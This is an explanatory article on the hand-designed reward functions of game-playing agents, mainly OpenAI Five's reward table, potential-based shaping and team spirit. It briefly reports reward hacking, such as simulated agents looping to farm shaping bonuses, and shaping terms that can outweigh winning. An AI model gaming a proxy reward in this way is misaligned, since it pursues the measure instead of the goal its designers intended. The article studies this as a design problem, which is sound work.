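# Hand-written reward functions in OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Gran Turismo Sophy

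## Why were these agents not trained on winning and losing alone?

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Gran Turismo Sophy are computer programs that learned to play commercial video games at or near the level of the best human players. OpenAI, DeepMind and Sony AI built them between 2018 and 2022. All three learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that collects more of it. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. All three teams added hand-designed rewards to the obvious rule for a game, which gives a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss. The added rewards were for things like collecting gold, copying a human player's opening or overtaking a car.

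### The three games

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and each team defends a base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march towards the enemy base. Players kill them for gold, which they spend on items that make their hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure inside the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of a typical game as 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. It played a version with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few of the items. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

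StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, usually sets one player against another. Each picks one of three races, starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources and builds an army. A player who loses all their buildings loses the game. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In 2019 their program, AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked human players.

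Gran Turismo Sport is a driving simulator for the PlayStation 4. A player steers, accelerates and brakes, and the first car over the line wins. Sony AI's program, GT Sophy, raced as a team of four cars against four leading human drivers, with 10 points for first place, 1 for last, and double points on the final track. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report two such events in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. The humans won in July 2021 by 86 to 70, and GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52. The October races lasted roughly 400, 700 and 1,400 seconds. GT Sophy made ten decisions a second, so the longest race required about 14,000 decisions.

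### How reinforcement learning works

The learning program, or agent, acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation of the game, and its policy turns what it has observed into an action. In all three projects the policy was a neural network (OpenAI Five's had about 159 million adjustable numbers). The game then advances, the reward function returns a number, and the next step begins.

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

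G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

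The value function is a learned prediction of the return from a given situation, and training compares actual returns with it. Suppose the prediction is 0.5, the agent takes an action, and the return is 0.8. The return was higher than predicted, so the training algorithm makes the network slightly more likely to pick that action in similar situations. If the return is lower than predicted, the algorithm makes the action less likely. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned roughly like this. GT Sophy's algorithm predicts a return for each possible action and moves the policy towards the actions with high predictions.

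The agents also need opponents to train against. In self-play, the opponent is a current or past copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does. OpenAI Five faced its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. But self-play can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, while nothing improves overall, so Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar against a league of differing opponents. In racing, plain self-play failed for another reason. A GT Sophy that had met only copies of itself was unprepared for a human who brakes a fraction of a second early, and would run into the back of the human's car.

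### Why a single reward at the end teaches slowly

A reward that comes only with the final result is a sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that sparse rewards cause two difficulties. Before the first success, the agent has nothing to guide its search, and after a success, it's hard to tell which actions caused it.

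The second difficulty is credit assignment, which is a severe problem in Dota 2. A winning team's five heroes make around 100,000 decisions between them, and the reward shows only that the game was won. Training then makes all of those decisions slightly more likely, including the blunders. Over enough games this evens out, because good decisions occur in won games more often than blunders do. But a single decision barely changes the chance of winning, so its effect is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. An accurate value function would help a great deal, since a jump in its prediction right after an action is evidence about that action. However, the value function has to learn from the same final results, so it is of little use early in training, when it would help most.

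Discounting makes matters worse. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead rewards carry substantial weight by the horizon,

H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds for OpenAI Five. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one two horizons away about 14%. OpenAI's standard setting for its smaller experiments was a horizon of 180 seconds, or γ ≈ 0.9993. From the first minute of a 45-minute game, the win is then about 15 horizons off and carries a weight of roughly 0.0000003. An agent with that setting and no other reward would learn next to nothing about how to open a game. A longer horizon brings the win back into view, along with the noise from everything that happens in between.

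The other two projects are at opposite ends of this scale. GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896 at ten steps a second, which by the same formula gives a horizon of under ten seconds, so the finishing line had practically no weight in training for most of a race. AlphaStar did not discount the match result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), so its horizon was infinite and the result counted in full from the first second. This keeps the training target the same as the game's objective, but it doesn't help identify which of several thousand actions mattered.

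Exploration is the other difficulty. Self-play in a two-player game reduces it, because one side nearly always wins and so receives a reward. But self-play doesn't give an agent a reason to try a different way of playing. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and fight well with them. Air units might be even stronger, but an agent that builds a few and uses them clumsily loses more often than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. The new strategy helps only once the agent can put up the right buildings, produce the aircraft and fly them competently, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random exploration won't find that sequence. Even a plan of just ten particular choices, each of which a randomly exploring agent makes one time in ten, succeeds only once in ten billion attempts.

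OpenAI did try training on the result alone, in a small-scale experiment with the horizon extended to an hour. To the team's surprise, the agent reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play scores 0 and a player rated 8.3 points higher than an opponent wins about 80% of games. It consistently beat OpenAI's hand-coded scripted program, rated about 100, but needed far more games to reach that level than the same setup with the hand-written rewards. From watching it play, Berner and colleagues also had the impression that it played the start of the game poorly and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, where a reward given at the end would be expected to help most. The version that beat OG was rated 254 after vastly more training, and it is unknown how high the result-only agent would have climbed with the same resources.

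### Shaping, and what can go wrong with it

The usual remedy is a shaped reward, in which the designers add shaping terms that reward intermediate events they think lead to success. If r is the original reward and F is the added reward, the agent trains on r + F. The agent is then rewarded sooner after it acts, and a partly learned skill can earn reward before it wins any games.

Rewards added to help the agent learn can mislead it, because it trains on the sum of all its rewards and the algorithm doesn't separate the added ones from those for what the designers care about. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

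In a toy version of soccer, the ball can be in the agent's own half (state A), in midfield (B) or in front of the opposing goal (C). From C, the agent can pass back to A or shoot, which always scores, earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move forward. Going from A to B to C and scoring then returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Going from A to B to C and back to A returns 1.9 for the first lap and about 7.0 in total if the agent never stops, so the best policy under this reward is never to shoot.

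In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of shaping that closes this loophole. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how good it is to be there, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential as it moves from s to the next state s':

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving somewhere better earns a reward, and going back costs. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, one lap looks like this:

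| Move | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based reward | Weight in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.81 |
| Whole lap, weighted | 1.9 | 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0 | |

Each lap earns nothing, but scoring still earns a positive return. The shot earns 1 and loses C's potential of 2, a net reward of −1 before discounting. The return for the whole attack is therefore 0.9 + 0.72 − 0.81 = 0.81, the same as without shaping.

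This works because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same weight, when it leaves. Over n steps, the shaping terms add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the last potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) states the 1999 theorem: under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it.

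Müller and Kudenko stress that every state that ends the game must have potential zero. Suppose that kicking the ball out of play from C also ended the toy game, and that this end state kept C's potential of 2. The agent's return for kicking the ball out would be about 1.46, more than it would get for scoring.

Under that condition, the guarantee holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one. But it covers only what the agent should eventually learn, not how long learning takes. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of learning methods, potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potentials as the learner's initial value estimates. Learning is therefore faster when those estimates are good, and can be much slower when they are poor.

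Perhaps for that reason, practitioners often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid robot learning to run, most successes in robotics have come from plain bonuses that lack it, and potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally. Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's reward as "modeled loosely" on potential-based shaping and add that the guarantee does not apply to it. Evidence from the games is therefore needed to tell whether its bonuses pulled play away from winning.

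### When winning is only part of the task

Such evidence is at least easy to define for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, because both games have a clear win condition and the software records the result. A Dota 2 team wins by destroying the enemy's ancient, and a StarCraft II player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The shaped reward may be a poor proxy for winning, but an engineer who doubts a shaping term can change it, train the agent again and count wins.

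Racing has an equally clear result in its finishing order, but drivers must also follow a code of conduct that is less clear. It allows minor accidental contact. For other collisions, race officials called stewards decide who was at fault and whether to impose a penalty, which forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Wurman and colleagues call the rules ambiguous and the judgements subjective, because stewards consider factors such as how the contact affected each car's race in the next few moments. Stewards also couldn't have reviewed all of the training, which took more than 45,000 driving hours for fast laps alone. GT Sophy received a signal from the game whenever two cars touched, but the signal didn't indicate who was at fault. Sony's engineers therefore had to write part of the goal themselves, as penalties for collisions, and then ask stewards and test drivers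 whether the resulting driving was acceptable.

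## What was OpenAI Five rewarded for, and how were the amounts set?

Dota 2 has a clear win condition, but only one of the 21 terms in the reward function that OpenAI's engineers wrote was for winning. The other twenty covered events that players generally consider good or bad, such as gaining gold, losing health or destroying a tower. Berner and colleagues added them to make credit assignment easier.

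### The reward table

Some of the reward terms refer to parts of the map. Three paths called lanes connect the two bases. Each team has three towers along each lane, numbered tier 1 to tier 3 from the outside in, and two tier-4 towers next to its ancient. The barracks stand behind the tier-3 towers. Destroying an enemy barracks strengthens the attackers' own creeps in that lane, and destroying all of them unlocks mega creeps, which are very hard to hold off. Shrines are buildings where heroes can heal.

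Heroes spend mana to cast spells. They gain experience when enemies die nearby, which raises their level. The killing blow on an enemy creep is called a last hit and brings gold. A player can also deny a friendly creep by landing the killing blow on it, which deprives the opponents of the gold and part of the experience. A courier carries items from the shop to the heroes. A team that kills Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, gets the Aegis, an item that brings a dead hero back to life.

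These are the weights that Berner and colleagues published in 2019:

| Group | Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Buildings | Enemy ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | Team |
| | Tier-1 tower | 2.25 | Team |
| | Tier-2 tower | 3 | Team |
| | Tier-3 tower | 4.5 | Team |
| | Tier-4 tower | 2.25 | Team |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| | Barracks | 6 | Team |
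| | Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | Team |
| Resources | Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
| | Gold spent on items without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo |
| | Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | Solo |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | Solo |
| | Deny | 0.15 | Solo |
| | Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team |
| Health and mana | Own health, from zero to full | 2 | Solo |
| | Own mana, from zero to full | 0.75 | Solo |
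| Kills and deaths | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| | Dying | −1 | Solo |
| | Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| Position | Each second outside an assigned lane (training only) | −0.15 | Solo |

All five heroes receive a team reward in full. A solo reward goes only to the hero who earned it, until a setting called team spirit begins to share it among the team. Destroying a tier-2 tower therefore gives each hero 3, for a team total of 15. A hero who gains 500 gold also receives 3, but the team total is only 3.

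Only the ratios between the weights matter much, because the training program divided all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so doubling every weight would have changed almost nothing. The penalty for a hero's death equals the reward for gaining 167 gold, and the health lost before dying is penalized separately. A full bar of mana is worth as much as 125 gold. Destroying a single barracks earns more than the 5 for winning, and destroying all eleven enemy towers earns a total of 33.75, although those comparisons hold only at the start of a game, for a reason explained below.

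The high weights on buildings are consistent with how OpenAI Five played when it began to beat amateurs. OpenAI (2018) described it as weak at last-hitting, a skill at which the professional commentator Blitz put it at about the median for Dota players. But its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy of giving up some gold to group up and attack towers. The link between the weights and this play is only suggestive, since nobody trained a version with a lower reward for towers for comparison.

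### Why killing a hero has a negative weight

Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6 in the table and a last hit has −0.16, but both actions still earn a positive reward overall. They also bring gold and experience, which have weights of their own, and the negative weights reduce the combined reward. Berner and colleagues considered the reward for a kill very high without this correction. They put the total for a last hit, after the correction, at about 0.4, which implies that the gold and experience from one creep were worth about 0.56.

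A separate correction for each event let the designers reduce the reward for kills alone, whereas lowering the weight on gold would have made gold from every source less valuable. The correction for killing a hero is fixed at the equivalent of 100 gold, so kills that bring more gold still earn more reward. It applies only to the hero who lands the killing blow, so nearby teammates gain experience from the kill with no deduction from their reward.

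OpenAI's 2018 announcement described the reward as mostly the metrics human players track to see how they are doing: net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. That is a fair summary of what OpenAI wanted the agent to do well at, but it would mislead anyone trying to rebuild the function. The published table has no term for assists, and its terms for kills and last hits are negative, where a reader would expect them to be positive.

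### Buildings and health

OpenAI split the reward for destroying a tower, shrine or barracks so that it would be less sparse. Two-thirds arrives in proportion to the health the building loses, and the last third arrives when it is destroyed. A tier-2 tower is thus worth 2 for the damage and 1 for the destruction. Heroes who take it down to half health and then retreat have each collected 1, so the agent learns something even from an early, clumsy attack. The final third makes destroying one building worth more than spreading the same damage over several.

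The reward for a hero's own health is not proportional. If x is the fraction of full health remaining, its value is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2,

and the table multiplies this by 2. The formula gives 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a healthy one, but it is much steeper near death. At half health it gives 0.719, or 1.44 after multiplying. Losing the first half of a hero's health therefore costs about 0.56, and losing the second half costs about 1.44. By quarters:

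| Health falls | Cost |
|---|---|
| From 100% to 75% | 0.25 |
| From 75% to 50% | 0.31 |
| From 50% to 25% | 0.50 |
| From 25% to 0% | 0.93 |

A point of health is worth five times as much near zero health as near full health. This fits the game, where a hero at 90% health can fight almost as freely as one at 100%, while a hero at 10% may die to the next spell. Healing earns back the same amounts, so the agent gains most per point by healing a hero who is nearly dead. OpenAI chose the curve at the outset and never changed it.

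### Subtracting the other team's rewards

Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, so anything that improves one team's chances of winning reduces the other's by the same amount. The rewards in the table are not zero-sum, because both teams can gather gold at the same time. In self-play, the two sides could therefore settle into a long truce in which each collects gold from creeps and neither attacks. If every hero gathered 5,000 gold this way, each would receive a reward of 30 before any other adjustment, six times the reward for winning.

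To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. In the truce, every hero's reward then drops from 30 to 0. A team earns reward only by gathering faster than its opponents or by stopping them from gathering. OpenAI gave this reason in 2018, saying that the subtraction keeps agents from finding "positive-sum situations".

The subtraction also turns every reward into a penalty for the other side. The table has no entry for losing the game, but each loser has 5 subtracted because each winner receives 5. Each defender likewise loses 3 when their team loses a tier-2 tower.

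Solo rewards have a weaker effect on the opponents because they are averaged over five heroes. Suppose that, at the start of a game, a hero kills an opponent who was at full health, and gains 200 gold and 200 experience. The killer receives 1.2 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, less the correction of 0.6, for a total of 1.0. The victim loses 2 for the health and 1 for dying. If no other hero gains or loses anything, the rewards are as follows.

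| Hero | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | 0.6 |
| Victim | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.2 |
| All ten heroes together | −2.0 | 0 |

The killer's teammates each gain 0.6 only because an enemy is worse off. The subtraction also gives the killer 0.6, which in this example offsets the −0.6 correction on kills.

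The subtraction also explains why the weight for a deny could be so small. An enemy's last hit, worth about 0.4, would lower the reward of each hero on the denying team by 0.08, so preventing it already has some value. Only the hero who made the deny gets the additional 0.15.

The method adds noise to the reward. Each hero's reward now also depends on what five opponents are doing across the map, most of which that hero did not cause. The value function has to learn to predict the resulting changes in reward before the training algorithm can correct for them.

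### Rewards that shrink during the game

Heroes become far more powerful as a game of Dota 2 goes on. One that struggles to kill a single creep in the first minutes can kill a whole group with one spell later. Gold, experience and damage all flow faster at the end, so without an adjustment most of the reward in a game would come from its last part, and Berner and colleagues found that the learning procedure would then concentrate on late play and neglect the opening. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

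0.6^(T/10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor falls by 40% every ten minutes, which means that it halves about every 13.6 minutes.

| Minute | Factor | Value of a tier-2 tower | Value of winning | Gold per hero that is worth as much as winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5 | 830 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 2.32 | 5 | 1,080 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 5 | 2,990 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5 | 8,300 |

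The team introduced the factor to balance early play against late play, but because it doesn't apply to the reward for winning, it also changes the balance between winning and everything else. Winning is worth less than two tier-2 towers at the start of a game, six at minute 25 and more than sixteen at minute 45. The factor does apply to the reward for damaging the ancient, reducing it from 5 to about 1.4 at minute 25 and 0.5 at minute 45, so in a game of typical length almost all of the final reward comes from the win term.

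Multiplying the shaping rewards by 0.6 every ten minutes has the same effect as a second discount with a horizon of 19.6 minutes, applied to those rewards but not to the result. This adds little to the ordinary discount when the agent compares taking a tower now with taking one in a few minutes, since the ordinary discount had a horizon of only three minutes at OpenAI's standard setting for small experiments. It matters much more when the agent compares a tower with the win, because the reward for a tower shrinks as the game goes on and the reward for winning doesn't.

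### How closely the design follows potential-based shaping

Only some of the reward terms come close to potential-based shaping, the 1999 scheme on which OpenAI loosely modeled its reward.

The rewards for health and mana come closest to potential-based shaping. Both are functions of the current state, and the agent is rewarded for the change in them, so losing health subtracts as much reward as regaining it adds. An agent can't gain reward by repeatedly losing health and recovering it, just as the soccer agent with proper potentials can't gain reward by running laps. The rewards for buildings also fit the pattern. A tower's damage is part of the state, and a tower falls only once, so the agent can't repeat the process to collect more reward.

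Even these terms depart from the exact formula, because OpenAI's table gives the plain change in potential, without discounting the new value. With γ at 0.9993, the difference is tiny at each step but adds up over many steps. Suppose a hero loses half its health and heals a minute later. The agent loses 0.56 in reward for the injury. Discounted back to the moment of injury with a horizon of 180 seconds, the reward for healing is only about 72% of that, and the game-time factor takes off another 5%. The net loss is therefore about 0.18, where the exact formula would make it zero. The resulting incentive to avoid even brief injuries is probably harmless in Dota 2, and possibly useful, but it is a preference the designers added, and the goal of winning might not justify it.

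The gold reward departs further from potential-based shaping. The agent receives 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and keeps that reward when it spends or loses the gold. A true potential based on gold in hand would take the reward back whenever the agent bought something, so the agent would learn not to buy anything. To prevent that, the designers would have had to give every item a potential matching its price. They chose the simpler rule of counting only income, and the small bonus for spending slightly encourages buying. The drawback is that a hero who loses gold by dying and then earns it back is rewarded for it twice.

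OpenAI Five received the rewards for last hits, denies, kills and deaths each time one of these events happened. New creeps arrive throughout the game, so the agent can keep collecting gold and experience from them, as the soccer agent did with its bonus for moving forward. Subtracting the enemies' average removes the gain when both teams do this equally well, but a team that is ahead and controls the map can gather more than its opponents for as long as it likes.

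OpenAI Five's reward also differs from exact potential-based shaping at the end of the game. Müller and Kudenko require every final state to have zero potential, so an agent would have to give back all the credit it had built up for towers and health when the game ended. OpenAI's agents kept it. Suppose a team has destroyed the three towers in one lane and the two beside the ancient, and can now win. The six towers in the other lanes are still worth 19.5 by the table, or about 5.4 at minute 25, and the team forfeits that reward if it wins at once. Under the exact scheme, the remaining towers would make no difference.

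Whether destroying the towers first would earn more reward depends on how long it takes. With a horizon of 180 seconds, delaying the win by three minutes cuts its present value by 63%, from 5 to about 1.8, and the tower rewards would also come with some delay. A very long horizon would favor destroying the towers first, because the delay would reduce the win's value less. In practice, the agent doesn't seem to have delayed winning much. Its two wins against OG took 38 and 21 minutes, both shorter than a typical game. Two games are weak evidence, though, and OG's players were presumably trying to stop it from taking the time to destroy their towers.

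*Gym-μRTS*, a research platform built around a much smaller strategy game, shows the same weakness more clearly. Its reward function gives 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each resource harvested, so three combat units are worth more than a win. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) notes that under both this reward function and OpenAI Five's, agents can collect more reward from other good behaviour than from winning. The obvious fix is a much larger reward for winning, but the project avoided this because, anecdotally, very large rewards can make reinforcement learning perform worse.

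### Where the weights came from

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, using what team members knew from playing Dota. They did not derive the weights from data or search for good values, but they found that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well. A full training run took months, so they had little opportunity to be more systematic, and they acknowledge that they settled many details, some of them large, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. They switched off all the shaping terms at once in a small experiment and tested team spirit and the lane assignments separately, but they report no experiment that varies the weight of a tower, a kill or a unit of gold.

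The reward function was the main way human knowledge of the game reached the neural network. Its table of rewards contained a good deal of strategic advice; for example, a barracks was worth twice as much as a tier-2 tower. OpenAI Five did not learn from recordings of human games. Altman stressed this in *Reinforcement Learning Progress* when the program first beat strong amateurs, but added, "we did design the reward functions, of course". Hand-written scripts supplied further knowledge, such as the order in which each hero buys items.

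The weights changed during training, but evidently only by small amounts, and not all of the changes were responses to game updates. In their main account, Berner and colleagues mention only minor tweaks when new versions of Dota 2 came out. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they include the reward structure among the things they changed as they experimented and learned, and they class "improvements to partial reward weights" with the changes too minor to list in their log of the training run.

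An earlier set of weights, which OpenAI released with its June 2018 announcement, suggests that the later changes were small. *Open AI 5*, a student report by Kollortz at Heidelberg University, reproduces it. The weights for experience, gold, health, mana, killing a hero, dying and unlocking mega creeps are the same as in 2019. The building weights also match, although they are presented differently. The older list gives only the bonus for destroying each building, which is always exactly a third of the 2019 total for that building.

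The older list of rewards and the 2019 table differ in three entries. The weight for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15. For ending the game, the older list gives 5 for the ancient's health, 2.5 for its destruction and 2.5 for the win, while the 2019 table gives 5 for its health and 5 for the win. Both total 10, but the later version doubles the win reward, the part that the game-time factor doesn't change. The weight for a last hit is +0.16 in the older list and −0.16 in the 2019 table, so either OpenAI reversed the sign or one of the documents contains a misprint. The 2019 paper explains the minus sign in words, so OpenAI at least meant to publish a negative weight.

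Kollortz says the list gives only some of the weights, so a term missing from it may still have been rewarded. The reward for the Aegis, however, can't have had any effect in June 2018, because OpenAI had not yet added Roshan to its agents' version of the game. As OpenAI added more of the game, the reward function had to cover more of it.

The rewards go back further, to OpenAI's 2017 program for one-on-one Dota 2, which beat several top professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the program's incentives as winning and "basic metrics like health and last hits", without giving numbers, and the 2018 announcement adds kills. Health, last hits and kills are all in OpenAI Five's table, so its reward function looks like an extension of the earlier one to a game with teammates and many more buildings.

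OpenAI later dropped the part of the 2017 reward that was for creep blocking. Skilled players block creeps at the start of a one-on-one game by walking in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to their own tower. OpenAI trained this separately, with its own reward, because it happens before the opponent appears. A team member later went on holiday, left a two-on-two agent training, and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps without a special reward. At least in this case, longer training made the hand-written reward unnecessary.

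The 2018 announcement shows that OpenAI Five could beat amateur teams even with one weight badly wrong. The version that beat them had a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level a hero could reach. OpenAI compared that version with one that fixed this bug and several others, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by the faulty reward. The error may have done so little damage because few games between an improving program and amateurs would have lasted long enough for a hero to reach level 25. A wrong sign on the reward for gold or towers would have been much easier to notice, because every game involves both from its first minutes.

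## How did OpenAI Five's five heroes learn to share reward?

Ten of the 21 terms in OpenAI Five's reward table are solo rewards, which go only to the hero who earned them. But winning a game of Dota 2 takes teamwork, and a kill often depends on a teammate who weakened the enemy first. OpenAI's engineers used a single number, called team spirit, to set how much each hero's reward depended on what the other four earned, and they raised it during training.

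### Five copies of one network

Five copies of the same neural network, with identical parameters, control the five heroes. Each copy keeps its own memory of the game, and part of its input indicates which hero it controls. The rest of the input is nearly the same for all five, because teammates in Dota 2 see the same parts of the map. In 2018 OpenAI said the copies had no explicit communication channel between them, but each copy observes its teammates' positions, health and spells, so it can respond to what they are doing. The 2019 version also pools part of the processed observations across the five copies.

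Using one network for all five heroes doesn't make them cooperate. Training changes the shared parameters to favour actions that raise the reward of whichever hero a copy controls. If that reward covers only what the hero itself earned, all five copies learn to play selfishly. In *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, Gershgorn (2018) reported that the heroes at first played selfishly and stole kills from each other.

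Giving every hero the same team reward is the obvious remedy, but it makes credit assignment harder. If one hero gets a kill while a teammate walks in circles on the other side of the map, and both receive the same reward, training makes walking in circles slightly more likely as well as the actions that led to the kill. These errors average out over many games, but until then they add noise. Berner and colleagues warn that shaping terms can backfire when they reward a hero for someone else's good move.

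### The team spirit formula

Team spirit, written τ, lies between 0 and 1. If hero i individually earns ρᵢ, and ρ̄ is the average of what the five heroes on the team earn, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 each receives the team's average. If one hero gains 500 gold at the start of a game, worth a reward of 3, and the others earn nothing, the average is 0.6. At τ = 0.3 the earner then receives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

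| Team spirit | Hero who earned 3 | Each teammate | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |

The team total stays at 3 throughout, so team spirit redistributes reward without adding any. Sharing within a team also leaves its average reward unchanged, so it doesn't interfere with subtracting the opponents' average.

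Sharing doesn't change team rewards, because every hero already receives the full 3 for a tier-2 tower. When team spirit (τ) is 0, a hero values the tower the same as 500 gold of its own. When τ is 1, the gold is worth only 0.6 to that hero and the tower is still worth 3, which matches the five-to-one ratio of the rewards totalled across the team. Raising team spirit therefore makes taking a tower more attractive relative to collecting gold, even though the weights in the reward table stay the same.

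It also changes when a hero should accept a loss for a teammate's sake. Suppose enemies attack two heroes at full health early in the game, and only one can escape. If the first hero stays and dies, the second escapes and kills an enemy. If the first hero flees, the second dies and no enemy does. As in the earlier example of a kill, a hero loses 3 for dying, the killer earns 1.0, and the subtraction adds 0.6 for every hero on the killer's team. The first hero's reward in each case is as follows, leaving out what the enemies gain from their kill, which is the same in both.

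| Team spirit | First hero stays and dies | First hero flees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.62 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Staying is better for the team at every team spirit setting, because the team loses one hero either way and staying also kills an enemy. But the first hero gets more reward from staying only if team spirit is above 0.75. Below that, training on these immediate rewards would teach the hero to run.

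OpenAI engineer Brooke Chan told Gershgorn that as team spirit rises, the heroes "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". The commentator Blitz, who played against the June 2018 version, compared it to "five selfless players". Both remarks fit the formula, but the agents were also getting more training while team spirit rose, which may explain some or all of the change.

In June 2018 the agents gave support heroes an unusually large amount of early gold and experience, although these heroes normally have low priority for both. Berner and colleagues report that as the later agents improved, they began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. A hero with low team spirit (τ) gives up reward whenever it leaves gold for a teammate. At τ = 1 the immediate reward is the same whoever collects the gold, so the agents can learn to leave it for the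 hero who will make the best use of it.

### Why OpenAI started low

Berner and colleagues say they ultimately cared about τ = 1, the natural setting when the goal is the whole team's success. They started with a lower value because sharing less reward reduced noise. This gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions early in training, when it still had to learn how to move, aim spells and survive a fight.

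As a rough calculation, suppose the five heroes' solo rewards vary independently and by equal amounts. At τ = 1, a hero's own reward accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the reward it receives, so training would need about five times as much play to detect the effect of one of its actions as at τ = 0. At τ = 0.3, the hero keeps 76% of its own reward and receives 6% of each teammate's, and training would need only about 2.5% more play than at τ = 0. At τ = 0.8, it would need about 79% more.

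This calculation simplifies real games. Heroes fight side by side, so their rewards rise and fall together, and an accurate value function removes whatever part of the teammates' rewards it can predict. The value function is poor early in training, so sharing probably does the most harm then. The calculation suggests that a little sharing does almost no harm, which may be why OpenAI raised the starting level of sharing above 0.

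OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 in the run behind its June 2018 announcement. In the main run, which began on 30 June 2018 and produced the agent that beat OG, it raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues adjusted settings during the main run when progress levelled off and later reversed some of the changes. They do not claim that the final settings were the best possible.

OpenAI published a more exact schedule for Rerun, an agent it trained from scratch in 2019 using the finished system. Rerun's team spirit stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, by which time it had a TrueSkill rating of 210. The engineers then raised team spirit to 0.8 over one or two days. They made no other scheduled change until day 20, when the rating was 232. The 22-point rise is large, but the agent was improving anyway, and there was no parallel run at 0.3 for comparison. OpenAI had planned to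 raise team spirit to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first.

### What the experiments tested

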